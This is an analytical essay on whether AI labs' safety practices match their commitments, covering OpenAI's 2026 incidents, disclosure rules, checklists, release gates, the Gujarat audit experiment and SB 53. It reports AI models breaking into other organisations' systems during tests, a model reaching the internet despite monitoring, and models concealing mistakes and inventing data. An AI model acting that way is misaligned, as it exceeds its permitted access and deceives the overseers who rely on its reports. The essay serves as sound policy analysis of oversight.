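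In 2024 OpenAI fitted its safety review of GPT-4o into a single week. *Openai safety concerns agi*, by techyes, quotes a spokeswoman who said that the company "didn't cut corners" and another, unnamed representative who admitted that the schedule was "just not the best way to do it". The admission is more credible, but it doesn't show that the review missed anything.

The same year, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company fired him for leaking other information, but that the real reason was political. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 drew on internal documents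 to argue that the company had abandoned its early safety commitments as it grew. Many of those documents came from Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI, and Amodei now runs its main rival. The documents were written at the time of the events, so they don't rely on later memory, but the people who wrote them still chose what to record.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its account in late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security that month, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. These measures are expensive, and OpenAI could presumably have taken some of them in the spring, when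 two employees were asking for better monitoring.

The company now requires monitoring for all tests and training runs of this type that use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It has also written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

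That last rule may matter more than any increase in concern about safety. On 27 June the test continued because the staff on duty saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless staff can show it is safe to continue, so a tired or hurried engineer who reaches no conclusion will pause it. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the June alert would have qualified.

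The new protections did not fully work at first. In late September, shortly before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had reached the internet despite them. It then found earlier cases it had missed and paused training for the second time in three months. A METR review published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage.

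OpenAI also set up a process for disclosing such incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI reports it publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
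| Larger investigation, usually involving other organisations | Later, with no fixed limit given |

The six incidents that OpenAI announced with the new process included cases of models concealing mistakes and inventing data. The earliest happened in October, about 11 months before the announcement. OpenAI may have discovered it only while reviewing old records. If so, a disclosure deadline would not have helped much.

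Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled have a recognised route of appeal to senior leaders. However, the two employees who wrote the emails had already reached top executives, who turned them down. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify for disclosure, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't have covered these events. If he is right, the public depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep to its own timetable.

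### Four companies and one testing vendor

Google, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these incidents and some at OpenAI came from tests that the same outside firm, Irregular, ran for all four companies in May. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over how the test environment was set up. Separate tests led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

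Constantin argues that people had mistaken what was largely a problem with one supplier, Irregular, for a series of separate escapes. If so, the four failures are weaker evidence of carelessness across the industry than four independent ones would be. But each company had trusted Irregular with a dangerous test. Irregular says it told the companies about the breaches in late July, roughly two months after the tests. If they hadn't known before then, none of the four had been watching its own models closely enough to notice a break-in.

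The companies disclosed their incidents at different times. Anthropic did so at the end of July, and Meta had done so by 10 August, when Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentioned Meta's incidents. Google did not confirm until mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. A ranking of the four companies by disclosed incidents on 1 September would therefore have put Google first for safety, although its model had been in the same tests and had done much the same thing.

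Google may have had good reasons to wait, such as giving the affected companies time to make repairs. Still, the example shows that a company can look safer in a count of incidents by not disclosing them. OpenAI has the most known cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to the Times, but it has also searched its records and published what it found. Kokotajlo, who thinks OpenAI's security is very poor, told the newspaper that other AI companies are not much better.

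Counts by outsiders can rank companies differently from the companies' own reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during its own security testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. This doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful, since the institute may have tested Mythos 5 for longer or on harder tasks. But the institute recorded the actions itself, so neither company could lower its count by not reporting incidents.

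Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic had also run its models without the safety monitoring it uses for the public when the models hacked three companies. The two companies that rank highest in outside ratings of AI safety therefore made a similar choice about their internal tests. Much of what the raters read is the safety evaluations that companies publish before a release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that these evaluations may not represent how the companies have used the model themselves.

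### Researchers and executives

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. They said the company had punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and an internal memo stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts.

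An outsider can't tell who is right. Wang says she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once been given for her work and had been unable to get removed. That could be a serious breach or a pretext, depending on facts that only OpenAI has. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, as the three researchers warned. If fewer concerns reach managers next year, it will be hard to know whether OpenAI has become safer or its employees have become more reluctant to raise them.

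David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned at around the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken" and that its habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises the essay and reports OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson didn't claim in the quoted passages that the reports he worked on were false. But readers could not have learned from a launch report that the person who led its writing had such doubts, or came to have them.

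The disagreement extends well beyond the people who left. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, from The New Voice of Ukraine, summarises a November Axios article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. Researchers at both companies feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and they accused their managers of putting the race with competitors first.

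Twenty interviews are too few to show what most employees think, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk. Some of the people Axios interviewed were convinced that humans can keep control of much stronger models, while others wanted to stop training new models for now. A manager who agrees with the first group can keep training new models and sincerely consider himself careful. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous the models are, and asking each side how much it values safety wouldn't settle it.

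Amodei said after Anthropic's stock market debut that the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident that its models were safe and under human control. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting growth ahead of safety. Some Anthropic researchers now say that its executives are also putting growth ahead of safety.

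## Which checks narrow the gap, and what follows for AI labs

Besides hiring people who care about safety, companies probably need checks that work when people forget, hurry or disagree. As a check, a personal plan relies almost entirely on good intentions, a checklist somewhat less, and an automatic gate or an independent inspector least.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, links a cue to an action. An engineer might decide, "If I open a release request, then I will start the full test run." If she already intends to test, the plan should help her remember at the right moment. It can't help an engineer who doesn't want to test, or whose manager won't let her.

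Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65. If results follow bell curves, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one.

Later estimates are mostly lower, especially when researchers measured behaviour instead of asking about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviour in which the effects of planning ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reports but only from 0.14 to 0.37 for objective measures. People who have just made a plan may be reluctant to admit that they didn't follow it.

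Research on diet shows a similar decline. Melum and Martiny-Huenger's *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026) lists three earlier reviews with effect sizes of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last falling to 0.12 after correction for publication bias. They suspect that many of the studies tested something weaker than an if-then plan, such as a calendar entry, which gives people no cue to notice. Their own analysis covers only strict if-then plans. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 people, those with plans reported eating about 0.3 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day. Every study relied on self-reports.

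Plans may also help less with repeated behaviour, such as testing, than with single acts, such as getting a vaccination. In a randomised experiment at an American gym, 438 members chose the days and hours they would exercise over the next two weeks, while 439 others recalled their past visits. The planners then averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6, a result precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 2 percent. The plans did predict when members went, since planners were 21 percentage points more likely to go on a day they had chosen than on another day.

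These were calendar plans, so a strict if-then plan might have worked better. But an engineering manager who collects her team's testing plans could likewise get a useful forecast and no extra testing. There seems to be no trial of if-then plans with software engineers, but the plans take a minute to write, so a team loses little by trying them.

### Checklists

A checklist puts the reminder on paper and usually involves other people, so it depends less on one person's memory. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO) in a diverse group of hospitals. Thousands of hospitals then adopted checklists, and the Canadian province of Ontario began publishing how often each of its hospitals used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety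 Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after the hospitals adopted checklists.

| Outcome | WHO study, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

In Ontario, neither the change in deaths nor the change in complications was statistically significant. The result is inconsistent with a halving of deaths, but it doesn't show that the checklists had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. A 20 percent fall would mean about 150 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the later period. For complications, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 10 percent.

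Ontario's hospitals said they used the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations from mid-2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, who doubted such figures. In most hospitals a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the list, and the hospital reported its own total. When nearly every hospital reports 99 or 100 percent, the figure doesn't show whether a hospital's teams discuss each item or someone just ticks the boxes.

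Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, where staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Much of that difference is probably due to the patients' condition, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the checklist.

Team training may explain some of the gap between Ontario and the successful studies. Apart from the WHO study, the only studies with effects that large either trained teams extensively or used a much longer series of checklists. Ontario required no formal team training. The early results may also have overstated the benefit, since the WHO study had no control group and staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review of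 13 studies, can't settle the matter because all 13 used convenience samples.

A software company that introduces a release checklist faces the same difficulty. The completed forms will look alike whether or not engineers did the work. The company would learn more by comparing the ticked boxes with the logs for a few randomly chosen releases.

### Defaults and release gates

Another approach is to make the safe action easier than the unsafe one. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) examines how the effort required affects whether computer users act on their intentions to follow security policies. Making the safe option the default reduces that effort to zero. In the Bonn password experiments, none of the students who hadn't been asked for security turned on the protection built into Spring. If it had been on by default, storing passwords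 insecurely would have taken them extra effort.

A release gate goes further and blocks the unsafe action. A typical one works like this:

1. An engineer submits a change.
2. A server combines it with the current version of the program and runs the tests.
3. If any test fails, the server refuses to add the change to the product.
4. If the tests pass, a second engineer must still approve the change.
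5. The release system sends the new version to a few users and withdraws it automatically if errors increase.

Suppose a company's tests catch 60 percent of serious faults when they run, but engineers run them on only half of the changes (all figures are invented). If faults are spread evenly, the tests stop 30 percent of them. A successful campaign for if-then plans might raise the share of tested changes to 60 percent, and the tests would then stop 36 percent of the faults. A gate that covers every change would stop 60 percent. If a quarter of faults come from configuration changes that bypass the gate, that figure drops to 45 percent.

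The last case resembles Cloudflare's outages. CrowdStrike had an automatic check, but it relied on the same false assumption that caused the crash. A gate enforces only the tests people have written, so the company still depends on engineers to write good ones. An engineer in a hurry can also delete a failing test or ask an administrator to override the gate.

However, these workarounds leave records, because someone has to make an exception to get past a gate. The company can count the exceptions and ask who approved them, whereas a test skipped without a gate may go unnoticed. Like a gate, OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts makes stopping the default.

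No randomised trial seems to have compared software teams with and without release gates. A working gate very likely increases how often tests run before a release, since it blocks releases that haven't been tested. How much safer it makes the product depends on the tests and probably varies a lot between companies.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Managers can switch off their own gates, so outsiders may want an inspector managers don't control. The best experiment on this took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors of factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

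Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although an honest one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

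The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
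4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the auditors. This showed how inaccurate each group of auditors was.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
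|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. It also made a report of compliance much more informative. Under the old system, at most 66 percent of the readings that auditors reported as legal were actually legal (56 divided by 85), compared with at most about 92 percent under the new one.

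The false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system put 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 percent there. A reading in that range complies with the rule without attracting attention. In the reformed system, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks, so some auditors probably continued to invent numbers.

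Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the reformed rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the difference. Who paid the firms and whether anyone would check their work mattered more than what the firms thought of their own honesty.

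About six months after the last audits, an independent survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It rarely closed plants slightly over the limit or cut off their electricity, but it usually ordered or threatened this for plants at more than ten times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

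The size of the fall is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but nobody randomised its timing.

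Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plant nor the regulator chooses the auditor, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network that includes the four researchers, doesn't report whether the statewide system worked as well as the trial. Auditors and back-checkers who meet year after year might learn to collude, and a two-year experiment could easily miss that.

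### What carries over to software

Software and AI companies usually choose and pay their own inspectors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Merchants pick the firms that scan their websites, and contractors hire their own assessors under the Pentagon's certification scheme. Nobody has shown that these inspectors skew their reports in their clients' favour, as Gujarat's auditors did. But they have the same incentive, and Gujarat's formal safeguards, such as licences and limits on repeat business, did not prevent the skewed reports.

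Back-checks may work even better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. If an AI company keeps a copy of the model and the exact test, a second evaluator can repeat the test, and any difference in results must come from chance or from how the evaluators did the work. The second evaluator doesn't need to recheck every report. If it rechecks a random 20 percent, a company that falsifies five reports has about a 67 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten false reports the chance is about 89 percent.

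Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it, so the experiment could focus on false reporting. There is no comparable measure for loss of control, and AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. If a test is poor, having a second evaluator repeat it will only confirm a poor result.

The number of qualified inspectors also matters. Gujarat could assign plants at random among more than 30 audit firms. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and four leading companies relied on the same one, Irregular, for security tests. A lottery among three or four evaluators would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but the same few would audit every company, and a bad one would be hard to replace. Evaluators would also need access to models and records that companies guard closely,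 while Gujarat's auditors needed only about a day at the plant.

Finally, honest reports changed what the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did because the regulator was ready to act on them and could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI audit that nobody can enforce might give outsiders better information about a lab without changing its safety practice.

### The case for and against self-governance

Supporters of self-governance say that a company's own staff know its models best and can change a test within days, while legislation takes years. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It said the science was too young for officials to prescribe details, so the state should let companies design their own safety plans and hold them responsible if a bad plan led to a catastrophe. That argument is compatible with some regulation, and Anthropic later supported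 a California law that requires companies to publish their plans.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members, argued the opposite in *The Economist* in 2024. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control of the business so that the company could put its mission before profit. Their experience on the board led them to conclude that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must step in. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the two had left, rejected this account of events at OpenAI in the same magazine. They cited a law firm's review, which had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the board's brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman.

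Taylor and Summers may be right about the dismissal, but they don't address the argument about incentives. Even if all its leaders are sincere, a company still earns money by releasing a model and loses money by waiting. OpenAI's board also commissioned the review, and the company published only a summary. The law firm may have done excellent work, but readers have to trust an investigator chosen by the organisation under investigation. The old system in Gujarat had the same weakness.

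A better argument for self-governance is that outside inspectors often know too little to judge. A government test written this year may be irrelevant to next year's models, and a company that must pass it may neglect more important dangers. This is a good reason not to let officials write every test, but a weaker reason to let companies report their own results unchecked. Gujarat's back-checkers only had to repeat a sample of the measurements, which they could do without knowing how to run a textile factory.

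The other main argument for self-governance is that committed staff see problems long before any regulator could, as the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did. Critics can cite the same case, because the executives were free to turn them down. Current and former employees accepted both points in the 2024 open letter on whistleblowing, where they argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep them from doing so.

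This evidence supports the critics' view that outsiders should have the final say on whether a company has kept its rules, but companies have a strong case for designing most of the tests. These positions are compatible if outsiders can see the results and recheck some of them. They conflict over who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Insiders have the best information for that decision but also the most to gain from it, and no experiment shows which matters more.

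### How current rules treat the gap

California's governor signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported, in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of the largest models whose annual revenue is above $500 million. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

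| Subject | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company writes, publishes and must follow it | The company writes and follows it, and sends it to the EU's AI Office |
| Before a release | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Send the AI Office a report on the model |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information |
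| Staff who report dangers | Protection for staff who work on these risks, and an anonymous channel | A promise not to retaliate |
| Outside evaluation | The company describes how it uses outsiders | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's good-faith exception covers sincere overstatement only if the company can show that the belief was reasonable. Suppose a safety manager sincerely announces that her company tests every model for loss of control, but the records show that it tested half of them. The company would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable if she could have looked at the records and didn't. The law therefore gives companies a reason to check their claims before publishing them. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because they can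 hardly break commitments as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues found.

Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, a company can't punish a member of its risk staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and the largest developers must keep those who use the anonymous channel informed about what happens. Executives can still read the report, disagree and continue. These rules may not cover an engineer outside the risk staff, although she might be the one who notices the problem.

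No one has yet measured whether either set of rules changes what companies do. Several leading developers already had frameworks before SB 53, so the number of published frameworks is weak evidence of its effect. Allegations that OpenAI broke the law aren't evidence of an effect either, since there would also be allegations if nobody followed it. A researcher could learn more by comparing how many of its checkable promises each company kept before and after the law took effect.

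Independent audits would make that comparison easier. SB 1047 would have required them every year, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators removed a similar requirement, which would have begun in 2030, from a 2025 draft of SB 53. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier companies. He and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

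If developers select and pay the auditors that the White House has told them to hire, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, though with better-known firms that have more reputation to lose. A regulator could instead collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditor and have someone else repeat a random sample of the tests. Gujarat's regulator tried its reform on half of the eligible plants in two regions before extending it to the state. There are too few frontier AI companies for such an experiment, but each runs many safety tests a year. A regulator could tell a company in advance that certain randomly chosen tests will be rechecked, secretly recheck some of the others, and compare how accurately the company reported the two groups.
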